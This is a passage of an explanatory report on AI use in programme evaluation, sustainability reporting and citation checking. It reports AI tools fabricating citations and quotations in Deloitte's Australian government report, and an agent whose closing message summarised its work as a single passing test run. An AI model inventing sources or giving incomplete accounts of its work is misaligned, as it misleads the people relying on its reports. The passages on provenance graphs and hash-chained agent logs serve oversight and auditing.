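An estimate of a programme's effect is more sensitive to coding errors than a list of leading concerns is. The list can stay accurate despite many errors, but the estimate depends on a difference between two groups that may be only a few points.

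Suppose a model codes the interviews about the training course with a sensitivity (another name for recall) of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90, so it wrongly gives steady jobs to 10% of the people without one. If the true share is p, the model will report

coded share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

| | True share | Correctly coded as steady | Wrongly coded as steady | Coded share |
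|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trainees** | 40% | 34% | 6% | 40% |
| **Comparison group** | 30% | 25.5% | 7% | 32.5% |
| **Difference** | 10 points | | | 7.5 points |

The coded share for the trainees is exactly right because there happen to be as many false positives as jobs that the model missed. The estimated effect of the course is still a quarter too small, because when both groups have the same error rates, the true effect is multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.75 here. As a result, the ministry might cancel a course that was worth its cost.

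Error rates that differ between the groups are more dangerous. Suppose the course had no effect on employment, and 30% of both groups have steady jobs. But it taught people to describe their work well, so a trainee who does odd jobs now says "I work with several regular clients", and the model codes this as steady. Specificity is 0.90 for the trainees and 0.95 for the comparison group, while sensitivity is 0.85 for both. The coded shares are then 32.5% and 29%, a false effect of 3.5 points. With 2,000 people in each group, the difference would be statistically significant by the usual test, and coding more interviews would only make the evaluators more confident in it.

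An overall accuracy score would barely reveal the problem, since the model is right about 88.5% of the trainees and 92% of the comparison group. The accuracy of 90% or more that 3ie reports is therefore reassuring only if errors are equally common among funded and unfunded proposals. The same concern applies to *Innovation Patterns in the World Bank Group Portfolio*, by Agapitova, Nedayvoda and colleagues, which used text analysis and generative AI on more than 7,500 project evaluations and found that innovative projects performed better on average. If a model was more likely to label a project innovative when the evaluation praised its results, the labelling would produce part of that link.

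The benefits trial of Consult included a useful comparison between groups. The F1 was 0.819 for people who reported a health condition or disability and 0.815 for people who did not. But two groups with the same F1 can have different error rates on a particular theme, and the score counts an error as correct if a reviewer accepted it.

### Correcting the estimate with expert labels

Evaluators can remove this bias without coding every interview by hand. They have experts label a random subsample, measure how far the model's labels are off on average, and adjust the full result by that amount:

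corrected share = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ))

The first sum covers all N interviews, and f(xᵢ) is the model's label for interview i (1 for a steady job, 0 for none). The second sum covers the n interviews in the subsample, where yⱼ is the expert's label. This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, which *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes as combining many predictions with a small set of trusted labels. The method works with any model because it uses only the model's outputs (*An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians*, 2025).

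For the course that did nothing, experts might label 200 interviews from each group:

| | Trainees | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| **Model's share, all 2,000 interviews** | 32.5% | 29.0% |
| **Steady jobs in the 200, by the model** | 65 | 58 |
| **Steady jobs in the 200, by the experts** | 60 | 60 |
| **Correction** | −2.5 points | +1.0 point |
| **Corrected share** | 30.0% | 30.0% |

The false effect disappears, although a real subsample would rarely match the truth this exactly. The evaluators must correct each group separately. If they pooled the 400 interviews, they would subtract 0.75 points from both shares and leave the false effect at 3.5 points.

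The method also requires the experts to label a random selection of interviews, because errors in easy or suspicious interviews do not represent errors in the rest. It treats the experts' labels as the truth, so if the trainees' polished descriptions mislead the experts too, the bias remains. The experts should also label without seeing the model's answer, unlike the Consult reviewers, who saw it. The evaluators should not use the same 400 interviews to choose their prompt, because the chosen prompt would probably look more accurate on those interviews than it is elsewhere.

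The corrected result is also less precise than one would expect from 2,000 model labels. In this example, the 95% margin of error for the trainees' share is about 5 points either way. With the 200 expert labels alone, it would be about 6.4 points, and experts would need to label about 340 interviews to reach 5 points without the model. The corrected margin for the difference between the groups is about 6.5 points, so the evaluators would usually detect an effect of 10 points but miss one of 3. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with software for planning how many labels a study needs.

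Related methods try to get more from each expert label. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) uses the model's stated confidence to help choose which texts the experts label, then corrects for the uneven selection. Design-based supervised learning also works with any sample for which the evaluators know each text's chance of selection. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping the model's probability for each label, such as a 60% chance of a steady job, can help compared with rounding it to a yes.

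### Conclusions that depend on the model or prompt

An evaluator also has to choose a model and a prompt, and another reasonable choice might have given a different result. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens. They had 18 models, with five to seven prompts per task, label texts for 37 tasks from published social science studies, such as judging whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, for instance that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones, first with human labels and then with each set of model labels.

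Conclusions were wrong about 31% of the time with the best models and about half the time with the smallest. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses where the human labels showed an effect and hypotheses where they did not. The models missed real effects more often than they produced false ones. The error rate ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on political ideology and framing. It was highest for results close to the threshold of statistical significance, where about 70% of conclusions were wrong.

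Prompt design explained less than 1% of the variation in risk, while the task explained 21% and the model's accuracy 8%. No style of prompt was reliably safer, but rewording a prompt could change an individual result. By trying different models and prompts, someone could find a false effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses that had none, and could reverse the direction of 68.3% of the real effects. A contractor that wanted to please the ministry could do the same and publish only the result it preferred.

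Those last figures are less surprising given that there were about 90 or more combinations of model and prompt to search through for each hypothesis. The models are also old, with GPT-4o among the strongest, and newer ones may well make fewer errors. Some conclusions would have changed even with very good labels, because a tiny change in the data can move a result across the significance threshold. However, Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, so real interviews are probably harder to label than the texts they used.

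They also tested 21 ways of using human labels to reduce the risk. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the rate of false effects was around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without a correction. Correction methods brought false effects down to the intended rate but increased missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. An evaluator who corrects for model errors therefore has to plan for enough expert labels, or a useful programme may appear to have no effect.

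### What evaluation bodies ask for

Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their choice of model and prompt before seeing any results, and report every combination they tried. The Millennium Challenge Corporation asks for some of the same information. According to Nelson and colleagues, it asks contractors how they will save prompts and replies, when people will review the output, and whether AI will help write the codebook or only apply it.

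Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence set standards for systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the studies on a question. Their joint *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (2025) holds review authors responsible for their reviews, including the decision to use AI. Authors should also report any use of AI that makes or suggests judgements, which would include a model that only recommends which studies to exclude. Cochrane's *Setting standards for responsible AI use in evidence synthesis* adds that authors must make sure AI does not make their methods less rigorous.

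The Independent Evaluation Group's *Quality first* goes further on disclosure, naming the model used, explaining how the group validated the output, and publishing the accuracy scores. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) opens with a shorter statement, which names seven models that coded and labelled data, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and adds that the team closely monitored their output. The statement omits which model produced which labels and how often each model was wrong, and readers would need both to judge a finding based on those labels.

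### Coding as interpretation

Error rates and corrections depend on the assumption that every answer has a right code, which many qualitative researchers reject. Suppose a trainee who left the course says, "The teacher was busy, you know how it is." One researcher might code this as a staff shortage. Another, who conducted the interview and knows that people from this trainee's district felt looked down on, might code it as a polite complaint about being ignored. On this view, both codes are interpretations that draw on what each researcher knows, rather than measurements of a fixed quantity, and the team comes to understand the programme partly by arguing over such passages. A model's F1 then measures only how closely its coding matches one reader's, and a team that gives the coding to a model loses the understanding it would have gained from reading.

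The Consult trials partly support this objection. Makinson and colleagues acknowledge that no theme is objectively correct, and in an earlier exercise two reviewers chose exactly the same themes for only 62% of replies. The Scottish policy staff also split a single theme about all legally protected characteristics into one for each characteristic, because they knew which decisions the analysis had to inform, which was information Consult did not have.

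However, the objection is weaker when evaluators use codes as measurements, for example to report that 40% of trainees have steady jobs. The ministry can reasonably expect another team with the same definition of "steady" to get a similar figure, whether people or models do the coding. The case for reading the interviews themselves is much stronger if the evaluators want to know why people left the course.

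Defenders of model coding also point out that people bring preconceptions to a text. One Scottish reviewer thought Consult made the analysis more consistent because staff were no longer projecting their own ideas. But a consistent analysis can still be biased, because a model applies the same slant to every reply, whereas the slants of several human readers may partly cancel out.

Evaluators can also test whether a difference in interpretation matters. Two experts can each code the random subsample, and the evaluators can calculate the corrected effect with each set of codes. If the course raises steady employment by 9 points on one reading of "steady" and 2 points on the other, the evaluators should report both figures and explain the difference. To study why people left, a model could collect every passage about leaving for people to interpret. Evaluators may decide to keep some material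 away from AI altogether, and the Independent Evaluation Group gives interviews with vulnerable people as an example.

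## Reporting against disclosure standards

An organisation that reports against a disclosure standard has to answer a fixed list of questions, whereas programme evaluators choose their own. Investors, lenders, unions and campaigners use the answers to compare organisations, which works only if they all measure the same things in the same way. Large companies in the European Union report on sustainability against the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS), which cover topics such as climate change, pollution and working conditions.

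In July 2026, the European Commission adopted a shorter version of the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS), with over 60% fewer mandatory data points by its own count. The new version enters into force on 10 November and applies to financial years starting on or after 1 January 2027, according to XBRL International's *Revised ESRS become law*. Mondaq's *Revised ESRS And Voluntary Sustainability Reporting Standards Become Final* (2026) gives 2028 as the year of the first mandatory reports under it. For 2026, companies can choose between the old standards, the new ones, and the old ones with some of the new exemptions, according to *EC Delegated Regulation on Revised ESRS* (2026), a comparison by the Belgian institute of auditors, IBR-IRE. EU lawmakers also agreed to limit the reporting duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees, according to the trade body Leaseurope.

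### Data points, boundaries and tags

EFRAG, the advisory body that drafts the standards, sets out the general rules in *ESRS 1* (2026). Each disclosure requirement consists of one or more data points, which are single items of information such as a figure or a description. Under the climate standard, EFRAG's *ESRS E1* (2026), companies report greenhouse gas emissions in three groups. Scope 1 covers what the company emits directly, such as from its boilers and vans. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity and heat it buys, and scope 3 covers those from the rest of its value chain, including suppliers and customers.

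| What the standards fix | For scope 1 emissions |
|---|---|
| **Data point** | Gross emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent |
| **Boundary** | The parent company and its subsidiaries, including their use of leased assets |
| **Method** | Seven gases or groups of gases, weighted by their warming effect, with nothing subtracted for carbon credits |
| **Period** | The same financial year as the accounts |
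| **Format** | Readable by people and by machines |

Companies have some choice of boundary. By default it follows financial control, but for emissions a company may instead count its ownership share or everything it operates. Suppose a company operates a plant that emits 10,000 tonnes a year, and owns 40% of the joint venture behind it without having financial control. The company's scope 1 figure could include 0, 4,000 or 10,000 tonnes from the plant. IBR-IRE warns that this flexibility may make reports harder to compare, and the campaign group Frank Bold argues that it undermines transparency. Companies must show emissions inside and outside their accounting group separately, which helps somewhat.

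A tag is a code attached to a figure so that software can identify it, for example as gross scope 1 emissions for 2027. Financial reports in many countries already use a tagging format called XBRL. EFRAG is consulting until 11 November on a draft list of XBRL tags for the new ESRS, and tagging is not yet mandatory.

Aid organisations have a comparable standard from the International Aid Transparency Initiative (IATI), under which they publish a structured file for each project with its dates, countries, sectors and payments. The standard separates a disbursement, which passes money to another organisation, from an expenditure, which buys goods or services. If a charity gives a local partner $200,000 to build a clinic, the charity should report a disbursement and the partner an expenditure. An agent that labels the charity's grant as an expenditure would make total spending on the clinic look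 like $400,000. Code can check that a project's sector percentages add up to 100, but it can't correct that label without information about what the payment was for.

### From invoices to a tagged figure

An agent that prepares such a report works through roughly the steps below. Ordinary code can verify part of each step exactly, and the rest needs judgement.

| Step | Code can verify | Judgement needed |
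|---|---|---|
| **Map internal data to data points** | Every data point has a value or a stated reason for having none | Which topics are material, and what a cost labelled "fleet services" includes |
| **Extract values** | The number appears in the cited invoice | Whether an unclear entry is a reading or an estimate |
| **Convert units** | 14,400 gigajoules equal 4,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) | What a bill means when it does not define its unit |
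| **Calculate** | Multiplication and addition | Which emission factor fits the activity |
| **Write the narrative** | Figures in the text match the tables | Whether the text gives a fair picture |
| **Tag** | The tag exists and accepts that unit and period | Whether the tag has the right meaning |
| **Check totals** | The parts add up | Whether any part is missing |

There is little reason to let a language model do arithmetic when it can call a calculator. Code can also check that the scope 3 categories add up to the scope 3 total, that meter readings cover twelve months without gaps, and that a figure is the same wherever it appears. This last check is similar to the scan for conflicting values in the reactor report.

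Unit conversions can be wrong even when the unit label looks right. *ESRS E1* requires fuel energy in net calorific value, which excludes the heat lost in water vapour. Gas suppliers often bill in gross calorific value, which is about 11% higher for natural gas. Both are measured in MWh, so software that checks only the unit will not detect the difference. Emission factors also go out of date. Under the latest values from the UN's climate panel, a tonne of fossil methane counts as 29.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide, but an old spreadsheet may still use 25. EFRAG allows older values where they are the most suitable available, provided the company explains which ones it used.

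The largest judgement is deciding which information is material, meaning that leaving it out or misstating it could reasonably influence the decisions of people who read the report. The company has to consider both its effects on people and the environment and the risks to its own finances. The same water use by a bottling plant might matter a great deal in a dry region and very little in a wet one. The new rules let companies settle obvious cases based on their sector, strategy and locations, and look more closely only at the rest.

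The rules also forbid companies from reporting an ESRS data point that is not material, except as clearly labelled extra information. EFRAG's earlier draft only said that companies did not have to report it. An agent that fills in every field it can find data for would therefore break the standard. IBR-IRE expects companies to need better records of why they left information out.

### A total that leaves out a site

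Suppose a food company owns two factories and has leased a cold store since January. An agent finds the gas and electricity invoices, converts one gas bill from gigajoules to MWh, and multiplies the energy use by emission factors of 0.20 tonnes per MWh for gas and 0.30 for electricity. These factors are plausible but invented for this example. The table combines scope 1 (gas) and scope 2 (electricity) for brevity.

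| Site | Gas (MWh) | Electricity (MWh) | Emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Northern factory, owned** | 6,000 | 4,000 | 2,400 |
| **Southern factory, owned** | 4,000 | 3,000 | 1,700 |
| **Agent's total** | 10,000 | 7,000 | **4,100** |
| **Cold store, leased** | 500 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| **Correct total** | 10,500 | 10,000 | **5,100** |

The agent missed the cold store because it searched for energy invoices, and the company has none for that site. The landlord pays the energy supplier and recovers the cost through a monthly service charge. Every number in the agent's calculation matches its source, every citation leads to the right invoice and the sum is correct, but the total is about 20% too low. An outside assurer who started from the cited invoices would also miss the store.

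The error also distorts the comparison with the previous year. If the company emitted 4,200 tonnes last year, the agent will report a fall of 2%, when emissions actually rose by 21%. A check that flags large changes would miss this error, even though it would flag the correct total.

*ESRS 1* clearly requires a company that leases a building to report the effects of using it as part of its own operations, regardless of which boundary it chose for emissions. An agent that found the store could still report it in the wrong category, because the emissions table has a scope 3 row for "upstream leased assets".

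To catch the omission, the company has to start from a list of sites instead of from invoices. Code can compare the sites in the calculation with those in the lease register and report any that have no energy figure. This check is exact, but it misses any site that isn't in the register, so it helps to compare payroll addresses and insurance policies too.

A site can also be missing for a good reason. A company that discloses the omission may leave out a newly acquired subsidiary until the following year, or activities that do not significantly affect a figure. Neither exemption fits a store that produces a fifth of the total. Another exemption covers companies that can get reliable data for only part of their operations, but it does not apply to gross emissions. If the landlord will not share the readings, the company could estimate them from the store's size and cooling equipment and explain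 the estimate. If it finds a material error after publication, it has to correct the old figure in a later report unless that is impracticable.

### Tests of tagging, extraction and consistency checks

Most tests of AI on disclosure tasks use financial reports, because these already have tags that researchers can score against. *FinTagging* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) used 142 annual reports filed in the United States and the full list of 17,688 official accounting tags. In one test, models had to find each reportable number and identify its type, such as an amount of money or a percentage. In a separate test, they were given the correct numbers and had to choose a tag for each from 200 candidates retrieved by a search.

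| Model | Numbers: precision | Numbers: recall | Numbers: F1 | Right tag chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 59% | 84% | 69% | 19% |
| **GPT-4o** | 59% | 50% | 54% | 18% |
| **Qwen3-32B** | 70% | 18% | 29% | 13% |

Qwen3-32B had better precision than the other two but missed 82% of the numbers. A reviewer who checked only the figures it returned would have thought it the best of the three.

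Choosing the tag was much harder than finding the number, because many tags differ only slightly in meaning. The search also limited the scores, since its 200 candidates included the right tag only about a third of the time. Even when the team supplied candidates that included the right tag, DeepSeek-V3 chose it only 21% of the time.

These models are now old, and none was trained for the task. A company that tagged last year's report can also reuse many of its tags, so the real job is usually easier than this test. Earlier tests offered far fewer tags, and trained systems scored much higher on them, with an F1 of 82% on a set of 139 tags and 76% on one of about 2,800. On the larger set, *XBRLTagRec* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improved on the previous best system by 2.64% to 4.47%. It used one model to write a description of the expected tag, searched for similar official descriptions,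 and used ChatGPT-3.5 to select a tag from the results.

Checking a finished report for contradictions is a separate task. In *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (2025), models were good at finding planted errors when given historical data, but struggled to explain the errors or connect them to the accounting standards. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FinAuditing*, tested 13 models on 1,102 cases from real filings, averaging over 33,000 tokens, and found substantial gaps in their ability to reason consistently across documents. *FinVerBench* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 60% to 90% on *FinAuditing*'s linked documents. *FinVerBench* itself plants numerical errors of different sizes in real filings to measure how error size affects detection. Where a standard defines how a total relates to its parts, code can check the sum without a model, so models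 are more useful when the relationship appears only in the text.

Schmoll and Jatowt (2025), in *Automated Analysis of Sustainability Reports*, used annual reports from 190 companies, mostly German and Austrian. The companies had to state which of their activities appear in the EU Taxonomy, an official classification of sustainable economic activities. The researchers removed the section with this information from each report and asked models to identify the activities from the rest.

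Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved the best F1, 0.31, when given only the company's name, industry, revenue and number of employees. It scored 0.30 with the name alone and 0.28 with the full report, so it was probably relying on general knowledge about the company or its industry. The full report raised its recall to 53%, but only 21% of its suggestions then matched the company's own list. Some of the unmatched suggestions may have been activities that the company overlooked.

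The models also failed to predict what share of each company's turnover and spending the taxonomy covers, doing no better than guessing the average for every company. This is little evidence about whether they can extract a stated figure, because the researchers had removed the section that contained it. *Scope3Trace* (2026) is closer to ordinary extraction. It combines fixed rules with a language model to find scope 1, 2 and 3 figures in published reports, and keeps the supporting text with each one. That would help a reader confirm the food company's 4,100 tonnes, but the software couldn't find the cold store because the published report doesn't mention it.

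### Fluent text and missing data

A language model can write a fluent paragraph about emissions even when the underlying data are incomplete. The sentence "We monitor energy use across our operations and continue to improve data quality" could describe a company with readings from every site or from only half of them. A person filling in a table by hand would at least notice the missing data.

An empty cell can also mean several things, and EFRAG requires a different response to each:

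| Why there is no ordinary figure | What the report should contain |
|---|---|
| **The company measured zero** | Zero |
| **The information is not material** | Normally nothing |
| **The figure is a trade secret** | A statement that the company used this exemption |
| **Suppliers did not provide data, in the first three years** | The efforts made, the reasons they failed and the plans to get the data |
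| **One site's energy readings are missing** | An estimate, with its main assumptions |

An agent should record a reason for every gap before it writes the text. If it replaces a blank with zero, the total will still add up and the tag will still be valid, so these checks won't reveal the gap. Estimates also need a label, because a model can easily describe a supplier's emissions calculated from an industry average in the same words as a meter reading.

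### Small organisations

The case for automation may be strongest for organisations that cannot afford a reporting team. Alongside the ESRS, the Commission adopted a voluntary standard for companies with up to 1,000 employees, and IBR-IRE notes that it has lighter rules for those with ten or fewer. Large companies that have to report are not allowed to demand more from suppliers of this size than the voluntary standard requires, according to The Brussels Times' *EU slashes sustainability reporting requirements by 70% to ease business burdens*. A supplier with 40 employees could have an agent read a year of bills and fill in one set of answers for all its large customers. Small charities are in a similar position, because some governments make publishing in the IATI format a condition of their grants.

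Without an agent, such an organisation might make a hurried guess or produce no report, so it makes sense to compare the agent's errors with those outcomes. But the tests above give little idea of how many errors to expect, because the American ones used listed companies and the median company in Schmoll and Jatowt's set had about 9,000 employees. A small supplier's records are simpler, but it probably has nobody with the time or training to check the result. Unlike a large group, though, it probably has an owner who can name every site, vehicle and meter. The agent could ask for that list before opening any invoices, and then point out each item for which it found no figure.

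## Tracing each claim to its source

A citation helps a reviewer only if it leads to a real document that backs the claim. A checker can ask, in order, whether the cited source exists, whether it contains the passage, whether the passage supports the claim, and whether the source is the right one and current. Software can do the first two checks fairly reliably. The other two take more judgement, and errors in them are harder to notice because the citation looks fine.

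### Checking a citation

Models fabricate citations often enough that it makes sense to check that every reference exists. Software can look up hundreds of references in minutes in a library catalogue, a publisher's index or a court's register. It should match the author, title, year and page together, because a fabricated citation often combines a real author with an invented title. It will wrongly flag internal memos and old books that no catalogue lists, so a person has to look for those.

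The second check is a text search. Code searches the cited source for the exact words of each quotation, ignoring differences in spacing, hyphens and line breaks, and for each number. This would have exposed the Idaho model's citation of a table that did not contain the containment pressure. A paraphrase is harder to check because it has no exact words to search for, but an agent can make the search possible by saving the passage it relied on next to each claim.

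A second model can compare a claim with its cited passage and output "supported", "contradicted" or "cannot tell", but models used this way sometimes output "supported" or "contradicted" even when the relevant evidence is missing. A team can test for this on its own citations by deleting the passage and running the check again. If the output is still "supported", it does not depend on the passage. The team can also change a number in the claim, which should change the output. Until a team has measured the model's errors on documents like its own, a person should read the passages behind the most important claims.

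For the last question, software can compare the citation with a register of active and superseded documents, like the one in the graph-based drafting system. But the newest version is not always the right one. The draft for the Farley nuclear plant mistakenly cited an edition of an engineering code that was too recent. Someone who knows the plant has to decide which edition applies, and whether a document about gas-cooled reactors in general is relevant to that plant.

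### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the IT system behind its automated welfare penalties. Deloitte was to compare the system's code with the law and the department's policy. Its 237-page final report was dated 4 July 2025. Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at Sydney University, noticed that the report attributed to a colleague a book he had never heard of. He found up to 20 errors and alerted the media, according to *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, an Associated Press story published by Castanet.

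A journalist sent the department a list of doubtful references in August. One of the department's deputy secretaries, Rishniw (2025), in *Urgent response requested*, forwarded it to Deloitte and asked for an answer the same day. The list and the press coverage together include errors that different questions would have caught:

| Error in the report | Question that would have caught it |
|---|---|
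| **Two books by the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford that do not exist, one of them cited on five pages** | Does the source exist? |
| **A journal article by Carolyn Adams that does not appear to exist** | Does the source exist? |
| **An invented quotation from a judge in a real court case** | Does it contain the passage? |
| **A real article by Terry Carney, under a wrong title, cited in support of modular software design** | Does the passage support the claim? |

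The Carney citation is the hardest of these to catch automatically. A lookup by author, journal and issue would have found a real article, and careless matching might have accepted the wrong title as a variant of the real one. According to the journalist's enquiry, the article argues against excessive conditions on welfare. A reader would have to open the article to see that it was a poor source for a point about software design.

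In a letter to the finance department on 2 September, Deloitte (2025) explained how the errors arose. The employment department had agreed to let Deloitte use a language model to analyse the system's code. But just before issuing the report, Deloitte's staff also used AI tools to shorten a summary of the court case and to complete and format the citations to match a style guide. One of the tools, Deloitte's own MyAssist, ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, both old models by then. Deloitte's reviewers corrected some of the resulting errors and missed others.

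For the second task, staff gave the tool the draft citations and the complete source list. A short script could have flagged any work in the finished citations that was not on that list. If the invented books were missing from the list, this would have caught them without a search of outside catalogues. A check after formatting is easy to skip because the task seems minor. But formatting was the last step, so an earlier check of the draft would not have covered the citations that went to print. Source checks therefore have to run after the last edit, whether by a model or a person.

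In its apology of 14 October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that it had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. By then the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had published a corrected report, dated 26 September. According to the department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), another corrected version replaced it on 3 February 2026. Anyone citing the report now has to check which of the three versions they have.

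Deloitte said the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations, and the department said the substance of the review stood. This could well be true, because much of the work was an analysis of code and did not depend on law books. Rudge considered the false quotation more serious than the invented books, because the report was effectively an audit of whether the department was obeying the law. He also described the academic works as "tokens of legitimacy" that had been cited but not read. If Deloitte could remove a source without changing the finding, that source was not supporting the finding, and readers need to know what evidence was.

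### The size of the refund

Accounts of Deloitte's refund differ, and some put it at US$290,000, which was the price of the whole report. The figure probably comes from the Associated Press story, which reports that Deloitte would "partially refund" the A$440,000 the government paid and gives US$290,000 in brackets as the equivalent. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) gives nearly the same price, A$439,000 or US$289,000.

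The amount comes from the department's own letter, in which Rishniw asked Deloitte on 8 September 2025 to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, including tax. A department spokesperson later told CFO Dive that Deloitte had refunded over A$97,000, or about US$63,000. The Australian Greens' press release *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025) reports that the finance department gave a Senate hearing the same figure, A$97,587. Deloitte therefore repaid about 22% of the price.

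A checker would catch the mistaken figure only by asking the third question. The Associated Press story exists, and its first sentence contains both "refund" and "$290,000". A checker who only searched for the number would accept a claim that Deloitte refunded US$290,000, and a model that misread the sentence might too.

### Invented references in other official reports

Deloitte wrote a health workforce plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador that cited nonexistent papers, some attributed to real researchers. South Africa's government withdrew a draft AI policy because it contained invented references. In one report by the EU's cybersecurity agency, 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong. Looking up each reference would have caught the invented papers in the Canadian and South African documents, and probably most of the agency's faulty footnotes.

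The agency's report also shows why spot checks are a poor substitute for looking up every source. About one footnote in 19 was wrong, so a reviewer who opened 20 at random would have had about a one in three chance of finding no errors. Checking whether all 492 sources exist takes so little effort that there is no need to rely on a sample. A person's time is better spent checking whether the cited passages support the claims that the report's conclusions depend on.

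### Linking a claim to the work behind it

Many claims in compliance documents do not come from a published source. An agent calculated the food company's total of 4,100 tonnes, for example, from a set of invoices. To check the total, a reviewer has to see which files the agent opened, what it did with the numbers and whether anything tested the result. Ordinary logs of agent sessions contain most of this, but they list events in time order, and a long session can have thousands.

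Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, describe a system that rearranges such a log around the claims. It runs alongside an agent without changing how the agent works. In their prototype, it saves an unchanged copy of the session transcript from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and ordinary software splits the transcript into individual records, such as a message or a command. A language model then groups these records into steps, groups the steps into phases such as inspecting data or testing a result, and draws labelled links between them. For the food company, the links might look like this:

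| Link | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses** | Calculation script | Gas and electricity invoices |
| **Produces** | Calculation script | Table of emissions by site |
| **Checked by** | Table of emissions by site | Test that the parts add up |
| **Supports** | Table of emissions by site | "We emitted 4,100 tonnes" |

A reviewer can start from a sentence in the report, follow its links to the table and the script, and open the original records behind each one.

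Kim, Miao and Liu tried this on two sessions with GPT-5.5. In the first, the agent cleaned a set of hourly air-quality readings and described the typical daily pattern of pollution. Its first script failed because it needed software that was not installed. The graph showed the failure, the repair and the successful second run. It also placed a table of missing readings next to the results, which matters because mishandled missing values would distort the hourly averages.

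In the second session, the agent added a function to a software library for finding routes through networks. It looked at how similar functions handle a location that is not in the network only after its first version had passed the tests. It then added the same protection and wrote another test. The agent's closing message reported a single passing run. The graph showed which test checked which behaviour, so a reviewer could see how much the evidence for "tests passed" covered.

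In these demonstrations, nobody measured whether reviewers found more errors with the graph than with a plain log, or how long they took. The links are a model's interpretation and could be missing or wrong. A false "supports" link would be a particular problem because it would give a wrong answer to the third source question while looking like part of the record. Kim and colleagues therefore call the graph an aid to auditing, not a source of truth, and keep the original records one click away. They also suggest building the graph several times for the same session to see whether the links stay the same.

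### Logs that reveal tampering

A reviewer also needs to know that nobody has altered the log. A common method is to chain the entries together with hashes. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, built a small open-source library that does this. The hash of each entry depends on the entry's content and on the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

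Here eᵢ is the content of entry i, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, and H is the hash function. The first entry uses a fixed starting value.

Suppose a log holds three flow tests of a reactor's cooling pump. A toy hash function, H, starts with a hash of 7. For each new reading, it multiplies the previous hash by three, adds the reading and keeps the last two digits. The second reading, 38, is below the required 40, and someone later changes it to 41.

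| Entry | Flow reading | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 44 | 65 | 65 |
| **2** | 38, changed to 41 | 33 | 36 |
| **3** | 43 | 42 | 51 |

An auditor who recalculates the chain finds that entry 2 no longer matches its stored hash of 33. The forger could replace 33 with 36, but entry 3 would then fail the same check, and correcting each entry's hash would make the next entry fail, through to the end of the log. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry with the same hash.

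Someone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every later hash, or delete the last few entries, and the chain will still be consistent. Ojewale and colleagues describe recalculating the chain as a test for truncation too, but it can only reveal truncation if the auditor has something outside the log to compare it with. A regulator that received the latest hash (42 in the example) every evening would notice both kinds of tampering with anything logged before then. Ojewale and colleagues also suggest registering hashes with an outside timestamping service.

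*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks logs by how well they resist tampering. At the lowest level, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. Above that are logs that only allow additions, then hash-chained logs, and finally logs with digital signatures, which outsiders can verify without trusting the system that produced them. A signature shows who vouched for an entry but doesn't prove that the entry is true, so an agent that holds the signing key can still sign false entries.

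Delay is a weak objection to this kind of logging. Nian and colleagues measured a tool that intercepts each action an agent attempts, checks it against a set of rules and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 actions, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. An agent that took 200 actions would lose about two seconds, which is often less than a language model takes to produce a single response. The 8.3 milliseconds cover the whole check before the action runs, so logging alone should take less time. However, Nian and colleagues developed the tool themselves, and the figure leaves out the cost of storing the logs and having people read them.

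### What a log must hold

Another person should be able to work out from the log what happened, without asking whoever ran the agent. Ojewale and colleagues list fields for the life of a model, from training to deployment, and Nian and colleagues concentrate on what an agent does while it works. For the food company's emissions figure, a usable log would combine the two:

| The log should hold | Example |
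|---|---|
| **The instruction and who gave it** | "Calculate emissions for all our sites", from the sustainability manager |
| **The model and its settings** | Name, exact version, prompt template and available tools |
| **The sources** | File name, version and hash of every invoice |
| **Searches and their results** | A search for "energy invoice" and the list of files it returned |
| **Each action, with full inputs and outputs** | 14,400 gigajoules in, 4,000 megawatt-hours out |
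| **Failures, blocked actions and retries** | A scan that the agent could not read, and its second attempt |
| **Checks and what they covered** | The parts add up; no comparison with the lease register |
| **Edits and approvals** | Who changed or approved the text, when, why and under what conditions |
| **Time and order** | A time stamp and the previous entry's hash |

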